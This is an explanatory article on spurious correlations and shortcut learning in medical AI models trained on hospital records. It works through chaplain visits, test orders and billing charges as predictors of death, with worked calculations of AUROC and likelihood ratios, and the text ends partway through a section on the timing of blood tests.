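# Spurious correlations learned by medical AI: the chaplain visit and other shortcuts

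## How hospital records are produced and how models learn from them

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease, to deteriorate or to die. Developers commonly build these models from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital file on a patient, which includes measurements, orders, notes, diagnoses and billing codes. The model learns patterns that accompanied the outcome in past patients and applies them to new ones. Some of these patterns come from the illness, while others come from what the staff did about it, which hospital the patient went to, or how someone filled in a form. A model that relies on staff habits or hospital markings can score well in testing and still be useless or harmful in patient care.

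*Spurious correlation* usually means an association that holds in the training data but misleads in use, because it does not reflect the patient's illness or does not last when practice changes. A model learns a *shortcut* when it relies on such an association because doing so raises its score. For example, a model can use a visit from the hospital chaplain as a shortcut, since the visit predicts death but does not help cause it.

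### One hospital stay, entry by entry

Much of the research in this field uses MIMIC, a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *EHR Safari* (Boag, Oladipo and Szolovits, 2022) reports more than 3,400 citations of the third version, MIMIC-III. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents the current version, which covers 364,627 patients and 546,028 hospitalizations from 2008 to 2022.

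*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), an article on an earlier release, charts one real patient's hospital stay. The patient was admitted to intensive care with a cardiac arrest, moved to a general ward, had an operation, returned to intensive care as planned and eventually went home. Temperature readings are clustered at the start because staff were deliberately controlling the patient's temperature. Vital signs were recorded frequently only in intensive care. Blood results span the whole stay, and each comes from a sample that a clinician ordered.

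The hospital's order-entry system also logs clinicians' requests for imaging, drugs, treatments and consultations with other specialists. Giving a drug creates a separate entry, because the nurse scans barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine. On the fifth day this patient had two active prescriptions for heparin, which prevents clots, and the scans show what the nurses gave. Radiologists wrote reports on the images, and a discharge summary described the stay. After the stay, trained coders read the signed notes and assign codes for up to 39 diagnoses for billing, so a model meant for use during the stay cannot have them.

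Hospitals keep records to look after patients and to get paid, and later analysis is an afterthought, as Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues point out in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018). An entry exists because somebody decided to take a measurement, request a test or write something down, and that decision is itself informative. For example, doctors commonly measure troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, only when they think a heart attack is probable. The presence of a troponin result in the record therefore indicates that a doctor suspected a heart attack, whatever the result was.

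Sicker patients have much more data in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared the amount of data on 10,000 patients who received anaesthetic services with their grade on the anaesthetists' standard health scale. Patients in class 4, who have severe and life-threatening disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. The timing of a test is also related to the patient's condition. In MIMIC-III, Boag and colleagues found that most white blood cell counts from between 4 and 8 in the morning were normal, and that the share of abnormal counts was noticeably higher during the rest of the day. This is probably because many morning samples are routine, while a sample taken at midnight suggests that someone was worried about the patient.

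Some entries mostly reflect how staff fill in forms. Boag and colleagues checked 57,783 intensive care stays for the expected order of events (into hospital, into intensive care, out of intensive care, out of hospital) and found it in only 79% of them. In 11,886 stays, the records showed the patient leaving intensive care after leaving the hospital, probably because two people had filled in two forms. A nurse at Beth Israel told them that the software produced more pop-up questions than most staff had time to answer. She said she recorded family meetings only in her written notes, while some colleagues also coded them in the chart, so a model that counts coded meetings is partly measuring nurses' charting habits.

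### Features, labels and prediction time

Suppose a hospital wants to know, 24 hours after admission, which patients are likely to die before discharge. A developer collects records of several thousand past admissions. Each piece of information that goes into the model is a *feature*, such as age, the latest blood pressure, or whether anyone ordered a troponin test. The outcome to predict is the *label*, here 1 for patients who died and 0 for those who survived. Death in hospital is a fairly reliable label. Others are less reliable. Ghassemi and colleagues warn, for example, that a billing code for pneumonia can mean that somebody screened the patient for it.

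The 24-hour mark is the *prediction time*, and the input may include only information known by then. The intensive care tables in MIMIC record both a chart time, when a measurement applied, and a store time, when bedside staff validated it. A reading that applied at hour 23 but reached the record at hour 26 would not have been available at the prediction time, so it must be left out.

The next step is fitting. The model turns the features into a probability of death, *p*, and a *loss function* measures the error in each prediction. The most common choice, log-loss, is −ln *p* for a patient who died and −ln(1 − *p*) for one who survived. For a patient who died, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights in small steps to make the average loss over all the training patients as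 low as possible. Because this average depends only on the predictions and the outcomes, it does not account for where a feature came from.

A model can also memorise its training patients, so the developer sets some patients aside at random beforehand and tests the model on them. This is the *held-out* test set. The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Take five held-out patients:

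| Patient | Predicted risk of death | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | died |
| B | 0.70 | survived |
| C | 0.60 | died |
| D | 0.30 | survived |
| E | 0.10 | survived |

Pairing each of the two patients who died with each of the three survivors gives six pairs. Patient A ranks above all three survivors, and Patient C ranks above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. AUROC depends only on the order, so dividing every predicted risk by ten would not change it. A model that reached the same order for an absurd reason would also get the same score.

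### What people mean by "spurious"

Critics who call a correlation spurious may have any of three different complaints in mind, and each calls for a different response.

One complaint is that the association is pure chance. In a dataset with thousands of features and a few hundred patients, some features will correlate with death by chance, and more data fixes this.

"Spurious" can also mean that an association is real but not causal. A *confounder* influences both a feature and the outcome, which makes them move together. In hospital data the obvious one is severity of illness. Very ill patients get more tests and die more often, so tests and deaths rise together, but cancelling the tests would not prevent the deaths. Statisticians usually call both chance and confounded associations spurious, and *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the machine learning literature, starts from that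 usage. But a non-causal correlation can still be a good predictor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both, and a model could predict the tide fairly well from the light even though neither affects the other. Similarly, fever does not cause infection, but it helps doctors diagnose it. Lack of causation becomes a problem when somebody tries to change the outcome by changing the feature.

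The remaining complaint is that the association is real in the current data but will not hold elsewhere, or will not hold next year. This is mostly what machine learning researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found that 126 (44%) objected to correlations that fail to generalise, while only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. They also fairly criticise researchers for rarely naming the settings to which a correlation should generalise, since every correlation fails in some setting. For a hospital model there are at least concrete settings to name, such as the next hospital that buys the model or the same hospital after it changes its rules for ordering tests.

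### A structural definition of shortcut features

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. The most useful definition for medicine comes from *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022), which uses causal diagrams. In these diagrams, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second.

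Their example is a model that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays from four hospitals. Some of these hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each prints its own watermark on its images. In words, the diagram for the training data has these parts:

- COVID-19 → changes in the lung → cloudy areas on the X-ray
- COVID-19 → which hospital admits the patient → watermark on the X-ray
- number of ribs, with no arrow connecting it to COVID-19

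A path in such a diagram is *open* when association can travel along it. A collider is a variable where two arrowheads on the path meet. For a path to be open, the analysis must hold fixed or select patients by every collider on it (or at least one of that collider's downstream effects), and must do neither with any other variable on the path. Both paths in the example are open, so cloudy lungs and watermarks both predict the disease.

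If the model is moved to a fifth hospital that prints no watermark, the path through the lung remains but the path through the watermark is gone. Bellamy and colleagues call a feature a *non-shortcut feature* if all the open paths between it and the target are the same in training and deployment, and a *shortcut feature* if at least one of them is not. A feature with no open path to the target in the training data, like the number of ribs, is *irrelevant*.

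A feature can correlate with a disease that doesn't cause it. The two may share a cause that is present in the training hospitals but missing elsewhere, or the feature may itself affect the outcome in one place only. For example, admission at night could raise the risk of death in a hospital with few night staff but not in a well-staffed one.

Given enough data, training discards irrelevant features by itself, but it keeps the watermark however many X-rays the four hospitals supply. Distinguishing a watermark from a cloudy lung requires knowing how the data were produced. Bellamy and colleagues propose that experts find the shortcut features and remove them before training, for instance by cropping the images. They concede that some, like the invisible signature of a particular make of scanner, are hard to define, let alone crop. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where people intend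 to use the model.

The definition also falls short for clinical records on that second point. It was presented as informal, since it doesn't specify how much a path may change and still count as the same. More seriously, it counts only associations that don't last as shortcuts. Chaplains may well visit the dying in every hospital in the country, in which case the visit would not count as a shortcut, even though it adds nothing to what staff had already noticed. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) similarly argues that features recording clinicians' judgments need a separate evaluation if the model is for use before clinicians have recognised the problem. A working definition for medicine needs to count an association as a shortcut if it either doesn't last or doesn't reflect the illness.

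### Why training favours shortcuts

A model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps separate patients who had the outcome from those who did not. In most clinical tasks, this is enough to explain why models learn shortcuts. Blood pressure and laboratory values are rarely enough to predict with certainty whether a patient will die, so an order that reflects a doctor's worry adds predictive information. The model with the lowest possible loss on that hospital's data will use it.

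A model can rely on a shortcut even when a sound feature predicts the label perfectly. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built an artificial dataset in which the sound feature always equalled the label and a shortcut agreed with it 90% of the time. They made the shortcut's values ten times as large as the sound feature's, added 298 columns of random noise, and trained a simple linear model on 1,000 examples. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than random guessing, on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

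This happens because, among models that all fit the data, training with log-loss drifts toward the one that classifies every example by a fixed margin with the smallest total weights. The shortcut's values are large, so a small weight on it has the same effect as a weight ten times as large on the sound feature. The model then fits the remaining 100 or so examples, where the shortcut points the wrong way, by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that this occurs when the exceptions are few and the shortcut and the number of noise columns are large enough. In their experiments on images and text, loss functions that push all the margins toward the same size reduced the effect. However, these loss functions are designed for tasks where the sound feature determines the label, which is rarely the case in prognosis.

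A held-out test does not guard against shortcuts when it comes from the same hospital as the training data, because it contains the same ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, where position and shape give the same answer. When the positions varied freely, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned position instead of shape.

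In a hypothetical example, one hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, 400 of them from patients with COVID-19, and another supplies 1,000, 50 of them from patients with the disease. A model that uses only the watermark ranks every patient from the first hospital above every patient from the second, giving an AUROC of 0.75. A random held-out sample from the two hospitals will also give about 0.75, however large it is. Within either hospital, all patients have the same watermark, so every pair is tied and the AUROC is 0.5.

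Much the same thing happens with real records. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment with a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using three network designs and five random starting points for each. The versions performed almost equally well on ordinary held-out data, scoring between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well a model finds true cases without false alarms.

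The researchers then altered the test records by shifting the time of day of every entry and deleting blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The copies' scores dropped and became more varied. Two copies that differed only in their random starting point reversed different numbers of decisions, mostly at different moments or for different patients. Some of the drop may be due to lost medical information, since kidney function does vary over the day and the deleted tests hold some information about the body. But the copies had clearly come to depend on the hospital's routine to different degrees, which was not visible in their held-out scores. They did not need to depend on it to score well, since a copy trained without the time stamps in a preliminary run scored just as well on the ordinary test.

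## The chaplain visit as a predictor of death

*Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* (Deasy, Liò and Ercole, 2019) describes the best-documented case of a model learning to predict death from a chaplain's visit. The University of Cambridge team trained a neural network on intensive care records from MIMIC-III and found that a visit by the priest was "highly indicative of mortality".

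### A network trained on every entry

Developers of mortality models usually pick a limited set of measurements that doctors consider relevant. Deasy and colleagues wanted to skip this step because it takes experts' time and discards information. They kept every chart entry, laboratory result and record of fluid output that they could tie to a patient, a stay and a time. This gave them 208,572,237 entries, compared with 31,868,114 in the standard benchmark for MIMIC-III. The entries covered 13,233 distinct variables, including administrative notes as well as heart rates and blood tests.

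The network handles all of them in the same way:

1. Each entry becomes a *token*, which combines the variable's name with its value. Numerical values go into one of 20 bands, so a heart rate of 84 becomes "heart rate, band 8". Entries in words stay as they are.
2. Training gives each token a list of numbers to represent it, and a weight.
3. For each hour of the stay, the network takes the weighted average of the lists for that hour's tokens.
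4. A recurrent network, a type that keeps a running summary of earlier inputs, combines this average with the previous hours and produces a new probability of death.

This design does not distinguish measurements of the patient's body from records of what the staff did. Once the network was trained, Deasy and colleagues used the weights to rank the tokens and see which ones it relied on.

The final group had 21,139 intensive care stays, of which 2,797 (13.2%) ended in death in hospital. After 48 hours of data, the network reached an AUROC of 0.86 on held-out patients. SAPS II and OASIS, two standard severity scores calculated from the first 24 hours, reached 0.70 and 0.66. The network already outperformed both after two hours, and its AUROC at 12 hours was 0.80.

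Deasy and colleagues worry mainly that a model that accepts every kind of input will "learn to extract trivial identifiers of impending outcomes". They give three examples from their experiments: an entry recording instructions about resuscitation, an entry assigning consent to the next of kin, and the priest's visit. They call these "tautologies" and suggest that a clinician could ignore them in the ranking and consider the next most important entries.

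This remedy is insufficient because a clinician who skips a line in the ranking still sees a probability that the network computed using that entry. Removing its influence would mean deleting the entry and retraining the network, and other traces of the same decision might then take its place.

The ranking is also a rough guide. For one patient, a man of over 90 who died 65 hours after admission, the network gave priority to the name of the hospital service and a note of no known drug allergies in the thirteenth hour. Deasy and colleagues say they do not know why. That hour had only six readings, and one of them had to rank first.

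It is unclear how much the priest's visit contributed to the score. Deasy and colleagues do not report how many patients the priest saw, what weight the visit received, or how well the network did without it.

### Tautology or validation

In a companion paper from the same year, *Impact of novel aggregation methods for flexible, time-sensitive EHR prediction*, Deasy, Ercole and Liò (2019) tried other ways of combining each hour's tokens. They write that the weights "validated" the association of "well-known mortality indicators" with death, such as a high respiratory rate, resuscitation instructions and "even documentation of visits by the priest". They therefore count the visit as evidence that the weighting works, although the other paper treats it as a triviality to ignore.

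Both readings are reasonable up to a point. If the network had treated a priest's visit as a sign of survival, something would have been wrong with the network or the data. The visit's high rank shows that the weights reflect real associations in the records. But this check would give the same result for a network that had learned a lot about failing organs and for one that had mostly learned to detect what the staff had concluded. Putting a high respiratory rate and a priest's visit in one list of indicators hides a difference between them. A high respiratory rate can appear before anyone has recognised that the patient is in danger, whereas staff or family usually call a priest because they have recognised it.

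The companion paper warns of another shortcut: if the network adds up an hour's tokens instead of averaging them, it may learn to count how many readings the staff took. Adding them gave the highest AUROC, 0.878, though averaging them gave 0.875, which was within the margin of error.

In the same comparison, an earlier benchmark model with 76 hand-picked features scored 0.870 at 48 hours, while the versions trained on all the unfiltered entries scored between 0.856 and 0.878. The patient groups were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that using more than 13,000 variables, including the chaplain's visit, added little to a careful selection of clinical features. The network's score therefore probably did not depend on the association it learned between the visit and death.

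Both papers are retrospective studies of records. No published account appears to show a hospital using a model that relied on chaplain visits, or a patient whose care changed because of such a model. The case is good evidence of what a network learns from unfiltered records, but it isn't evidence that patients were harmed.

Using only the early part of the record did not exclude the visit. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), a study of what networks learn from hospital records, warns that comfort-care orders near the end of a stay can reveal a death, and it treats the first 48 hours as "leakage-safe". Deasy and colleagues used only those hours, and their data still included the priest's visit. The people at the bedside can already know on the first day that a patient is dying.

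### Who calls the chaplain, and when

A hospital chaplain gives spiritual care to patients and families of any faith or none. *The Patient Is Dying, Please Call the Chaplain* (Choi, Curlin and Cox, 2015) covers six months of adult intensive care admissions at Duke University's medical center. Chaplains were involved in 248 (5.9%) of the 4,169 admissions, but they saw 197 (80%) of the 246 patients who died in intensive care. The median time was two days from admission to the visit, and one day from the visit to death or discharge from the unit. Choi and colleagues conclude that the service is mainly for dying patients and their families, which would explain why a visit predicts death so well.

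Physicians requested only 4% of the chaplain visits in the Duke study, according to Relias Media's report *Chaplain visits in ICU uncommon, study finds*. Families requested 19%, chaplains started 17% themselves and nurses requested 15%. These figures don't account for almost half the visits, but they show that a visit often reflects what a relative or a nurse had noticed, and not only a doctor's prognosis.

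Clinicians' attitudes help explain the timing of chaplain visits. Choi, Chow and colleagues surveyed 219 intensive care clinicians for *Intensive Care Clinicians' Views on the Role of Chaplains* (2019). All groups found chaplains helpful when a patient was dying, but physicians found them less helpful in other situations. If staff see chaplains mainly as support for the dying, they will call them mainly for dying patients, and the records will show a strong association between visits and death.

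Chaplain visits are associated with death because someone calls the chaplain after recognising that a worsening patient is near death. Severity of illness is the confounder, as it is with tests, but a visit reflects severity only after a person has noticed it.

When chaplains are called differs between hospitals and between units. Within Duke, Relias Media reports, chaplain visits were most common in the medical intensive care unit, at 13%, and least common in the cardiothoracic unit, at 2%. Oakland University's *OUWB medical student leads research on importance of hospital chaplains* describes a study of 2,373 visits to 1,315 patients at another American hospital over three months in 2021. Visits there were more frequent for patients admitted as emergencies and for reasons related to self-harm. The hospital had only recently begun to document chaplains' work in detail, so its older records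 would contain much less about it.

Some hospitals don't provide pastoral care. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) cites a 2015 survey in which 70% of 4,862 hospitals provided it, up from 53% in 2002. In the remaining hospitals, the feature would be blank for every patient. The association between visits and death therefore changes from place to place, which makes the visit a shortcut even for researchers who use that word only for associations that don't hold everywhere.

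### The visit as a one-feature model

The Duke counts are enough to work out how well the visit predicts death on its own. Assume that the 197 patients who saw a chaplain and died are among the 248 who saw one, and count each admission as one patient. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Died in intensive care | Left intensive care alive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaplain visit | 197 | 51 | 248 |
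| No chaplain visit | 49 | 3,872 | 3,921 |
| Total | 246 | 3,923 | 4,169 |

The risk of death was 197/248 = 79.4% with a visit and 49/3,921 = 1.2% without one, a ratio of about 64. *Sensitivity*, the share of deaths that the feature flags, was 197/246 = 80.1%. *Specificity*, the share of survivors that it does not flag, was 3,872/3,923 = 98.7%.

Of the patients who died, 80.1% had a visit, compared with 1.3% of survivors. Dividing the first share by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, about 62, which measures how far a visit should move an estimate of the risk. Before taking visits into account, the odds of death are 246 to 3,923, or 0.063. Multiplying by 62 gives odds of about 3.9 for a patient with a visit, or a risk of 79%. For a patient without a visit, the likelihood ratio is 19.9% / 98.7%, or 0.20, so the odds fall to a fifth of 0.063. Other records of end-of-life decisions are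 similarly strong predictors. In a model by Ramadan and Liu (2025), the billing code for palliative care had an odds ratio of 98 for death in hospital.

The AUROC is calculated by pairing each patient who died with each survivor, which makes 246 × 3,923 = 965,058 pairs. The feature ranks 762,784 of them correctly and 2,499 wrongly, and the other 199,775 are ties. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUROC of 0.89. For any yes-or-no feature, the AUROC equals (sensitivity + specificity)/2, here (0.801 + 0.987)/2.

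One feature with no physiology in it thus scores 0.89, while the Cambridge network scored 0.86 with 13,233 variables, though the two figures are not directly comparable. The hospitals differ, and Choi and colleagues counted only deaths in intensive care. Most importantly, the Duke table includes visits from any point in the stay, whereas a model that makes its prediction at 48 hours can't use later visits.

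The median visit took place two days after admission, so a rough correction is to assume that half the visits in each group had happened by 48 hours. Sensitivity then drops to about 40%, specificity rises slightly to 99.3%, and the AUROC falls to 0.70. (This ignores patients who died or left before 48 hours.) An early visit would still be a strong sign of death, but most of the patients who died would not have had one yet.

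Patients who leave intensive care alive may still be dying. *Chaplain Care in the Intensive Care Unit at the End of Life* (McCurry, Jennett and colleagues, 2021) looked at patients whom chaplains had visited and counted discharge to a hospice or palliative care facility, as well as death, as an end-of-life course. Some of the 51 Duke patients who had a visit and left the unit alive may have been dying too, which would make the visit an even better marker of dying than the table suggests.

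### A chaplain for every patient

Now suppose the hospital starts sending a chaplain to everyone in intensive care, but the patients are as ill as before and the visits do not affect who dies.

| | Chaplain when somebody calls | Chaplain for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a visit | 248 | 4,169 |
| Risk of death with a visit | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| Risk of death without a visit | 1.2% | no such patients |
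| Sensitivity | 80.1% | 100% |
| Specificity | 98.7% | 0% |
| Likelihood ratio of a visit | 62 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The visit now has no predictive value, because every patient has one. A model trained on the old records would still assign each patient a 79.4% risk of death. It would predict 3,312 deaths, but only 246 occurred.

A smaller change in policy is harder to notice, because the AUROC can stay high while the predicted probabilities become badly wrong. Suppose chaplains keep answering calls as before but also make routine visits to a random tenth of the other patients. About 640 patients then have a visit, and about 202 of them die. The AUROC falls only from 0.89 to 0.85, which few people would worry about. But the risk of death after a visit falls from 79% to 32%, so the old model overstates it by a factor of 2.5.

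Hospitals already differ in this way. The Regenstrief Institute reports that in an Indiana trial of chaplain care, patients receiving the usual care saw a chaplain twice on average during their stay in intensive care. These patients were not typical, because they were too ill to make their own decisions. Still, a model that had learned the pattern at Duke, where about 94% of admissions involved no chaplain, would overestimate the risk of death for many of them.

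Researchers have also seen a feature lose its value in this way in real data. *Clinical Machine Learning Can Perform Well by Learning the Dataset* tested ranking patients only by the date of their recording. On hidden validation data, this ranking reached an AUROC of 0.751, almost equal to the best official entry's 0.752. As with the chaplain, the prediction depended on a rule that people had set. Patients counted as free of the outcome only after at least 2,192 days of follow-up, so their recordings tended to come from earlier years. When the researchers removed the timing that came from this rule, the date's score fell from 0.690 to 0.527, close to chance.

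### When the correlation is useful

At Duke, patients who saw a chaplain really were far more likely to die, so a model that ignored the visits would lose information. Whether the visit is a good feature depends on how people will use the prediction.

Using chaplain visits to predict death does the least harm when nobody will base a patient's treatment on the prediction. A hospital might want to know whether it had more dying patients in intensive care this year than last. Chaplain visits would be a reasonable marker as long as staff called chaplains for the same reasons in both years. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the visit came late or had no effect on the death.

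Comparing the case mix of different hospitals is similar but requires more caution. Deasy and colleagues suggest that their network could help to benchmark the quality of intensive care, which means comparing the number of deaths with the number expected given how ill the patients were. If two hospitals call chaplains by the same rule, visits can help to describe how ill their patients were. If one of them sends a chaplain to everybody, a model trained at the other will predict far too many deaths there, and the hospital will look safer than it is. Even under the same rule, when a patient deteriorates because of a mistake in the hospital, the family may well call the chaplain. The visit would then raise the patient's predicted risk and partly hide the mistake. For judging quality, it is safer to use only how ill patients were on arrival.

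#### Early warning

An early-warning model is supposed to find patients the staff are not yet worried about. Stanford Medicine's *How AI can improve end of life care* (2018) describes a model that estimates the chance of dying within 12 months, so that doctors can talk to patients about their wishes in time. It is meant to identify people who are "sicker than we realize". A chaplain's visit is nearly useless for this, because by then somebody has usually realised how sick the patient is.

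The Duke table shows that the feature does this task badly. An alarm that went off at every chaplain visit would be right 79% of the time, which is excellent for a hospital alarm, but it would go off for patients whose families or nurses were already preparing for a death. The 49 patients who died without seeing a chaplain would probably have benefited most from a warning. The feature assigns each of them a risk of 1.2%, just over a fifth of the unit's average. Among patients without a visit, its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

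A chaplain visit also typically comes a day before death or discharge, which is too late to give clinicians enough time for conversations about care. OSF HealthCare, a hospital group in Illinois, built a model to predict death between 5 and 90 days after the start of an admission. It chose this period so that clinicians would have enough time for these conversations and the need for them would still be clear.

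Karandeep Singh, who helped to run AI at the Michigan Medicine hospitals, says in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Anticipating AI failures in healthcare with Dr. Karandeep Singh* (2024) that hospitals have little to gain from a model that sends staff to patients they were already going to see, to do things they were already going to do. At Michigan, a model scores every inpatient every 30 minutes, and each morning the emergency team checks on the 20 patients at the top of the list. If chaplain visits raised the score, patients staff already knew were dying would take some of those 20 places.

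Singh also gives an example of a correct prediction that calls for a different response. When his team tried to reproduce a model of acute kidney injury, one of the strongest predictors was a billing code for patients coming in for something like kidney cancer, probably to have a kidney removed or treated. Removing a kidney reduces kidney function, but no doctor would cancel the cancer treatment because of the alert. The prediction might still help doctors plan care around the treatment.

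The best argument for keeping the chaplain's visit in a warning model is that the doctor may not know about it. At Duke, chaplains spoke with nurses after 57% of their visits but with physicians after only 6%, and for 22% the chart showed no communication with the team. Physicians also requested few of the visits, so a doctor could sometimes learn from the record that a family or a nurse expected a death. But the hospital could simply notify the doctor of the visit. If a model includes the visit in a risk score, the doctor sees a higher number and may mistake a colleague's or a relative's opinion for new evidence about the patient's body.

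One alternative is to treat such decisions as the standard that a model has to beat. *Death versus Data Science* (Ahmad, Eckert and colleagues, 2018) did this with hospice enrolment, which in the United States requires a clinician's estimate that the patient has less than six months to live. It counted each enrolment as the health system's own prediction of death and compared these predictions with a model's for 48,365 patients. Enrolment predicted 37% of the deaths and the model predicted 41%. The paper reports AUROCs of 0.71 for enrolment and 0.79 for the model, but the first figure can't be right. The AUROC of a yes-or-no feature is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so a feature that catches 37% of deaths can score at most 0.685. The model's gain in deaths caught is modest, and it is a better measure of what the model adds than its AUROC alone.

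The same team did not apply this idea consistently. For a second hospital system, their model's inputs included past spending on hospice care. A model meant to prompt earlier hospice referrals could therefore partly rely on referrals that had already happened.

#### Choosing treatment

A doctor deciding whether to continue intensive treatment needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it. The 79% risk after a chaplain's visit is not an estimate of either. It is an average over patients whose families had chosen comfort care, patients whose treatment was failing, and patients who were simply religious. Some of the deaths may have followed a decision to stop treatment, so the risk may partly reflect the same choice the doctor is now making.

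Deasy and colleagues suggest that predictions like theirs could guide time-limited trials of intensive care, in which doctors treat for a set period and then decide whether to continue. Because the inputs include the priest's visit, a family's request for a priest could raise the predicted risk and count in favour of stopping, even though most families who make this request are not judging whether treatment will work.

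#### Advice on chaplaincy

The correlation is most misleading when it is used to judge the effect of chaplain visits. If the 248 Duke patients who had a visit had died at the same rate as the others, about 3 would have died instead of 197. Someone who read the table as cause and effect would conclude that abolishing chaplaincy would save 194 lives in six months. Most people would see the mistake because they know what chaplains do, but it would be much easier to make with an unfamiliar drug or laboratory order.

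The association reverses when hospitals are compared. *A national study of chaplaincy services and end-of-life outcomes* found that hospitals with chaplaincy services had somewhat lower rates of death in hospital and higher rates of hospice enrolment. The study suggests that conversations with chaplains may help patients act on their values, and most people would prefer to die at home. If this is right, chaplains affect where some patients die, and a model trained to predict death in hospital would count a patient who went home to die as a survivor.

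A trial can help a hospital decide whether to hire another chaplain, which a model that predicts who will die can't do. The Indiana trial followed 128 pairs of intensive care patients and the people making decisions for them, usually relatives. One group had the usual care, with an average of two chaplain visits, and the other had an average of four. Baptist Standard's *New study confirms chaplains' impact on ICU families* reports that the decision-makers in the second group had greater spiritual well-being and were three times as likely to have a clinically important reduction in anxiety.

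## Clinicians' decisions used as predictors

A chaplain's visit is one of many entries in a medical record that reflect what people at the bedside thought about a patient. Blood tests, scans, prescriptions and requests for a specialist can predict death in the same way. For example, a clinician who examines a worsening patient and suspects something serious may order a test of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. A model trained on thousands of such records learns that patients with this order often die, so it predicts a high risk of death for the next patient with the order, even before the laboratory has a result.

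Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, use the term *clinician-initiated data* for test orders, prescriptions, diagnoses, referrals and procedures that come from a decision about the particular patient. The term excludes routine orders and direct measurements of the body. For example, an order for a blood test at midnight counts as clinician-initiated data, but the test result is a measurement and does not. If the ward takes the same blood sample from everyone at six in the morning, the order is routine and doesn't count either.

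### Predicting death from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used charge details, the itemised lists behind American hospital bills, to test how well clinicians' decisions predict outcomes without any measurements. These lists show what the hospital did and used, but not test results, vital signs or notes. One heart attack patient's first day included charges for an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, aspirin, heparin and a bed with heart monitoring. A doctor could guess the suspected diagnosis from these charges alone.

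Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues had data on 42.9 million admissions of more than one day at 973 hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their simplest model used only demographics, such as age, sex and type of insurance. Another added information available on arrival, such as whether the admission was an emergency. The fullest model, a recurrent network, also used every charge from the first calendar day. They compared its AUROCs with those of a published benchmark, which had used the complete records of 216,221 patients, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

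| Outcome | First-day charges | Complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

*Behind the paper*, a companion article, reports an average input of 120 features per patient for the charges model and 217,000 for the benchmark. The charges model also used data from a shorter period. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., it had half an hour of data, while the benchmark always had 24 hours.

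Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should first have to beat the charges model. This requirement is sensible, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. For death, the benchmark ranked 5 in 100 pairs of patients wrongly, compared with 11 for the charges model. The charges model also used the patient's age and route of admission, which don't reflect clinicians' suspicions. Even a charge for an intensive care bed may reflect an obvious fact about the patient more than a doctor's hunch. Two models can also reach similar scores using different information, because very ill patients have both abnormal results and long bills.

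Another experiment better fits the explanation given by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues. The model trained on all admissions did worse on heart attack patients than a model trained only on heart attack admissions. They suggest that the same action has different meanings in different groups. For instance, a troponin order sets a patient apart from most others in the hospital, but it hardly distinguishes one heart attack patient from another, since nearly all of them will have had the test.

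### The timing of blood tests

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) tested the order and the result of each laboratory test as separate predictors of survival. They studied 272 common tests in all 669,452 eligible patients who visited two large Boston hospitals in a single year. For each test, they picked one result per patient at random and built small models to predict whether the patient would be alive three years after the end of that year. One model used the result, including any flag for an abnormally high or low value. Another ignored the result and used the hour and day of the order and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind, if there was one. Both models also used age, sex and race.

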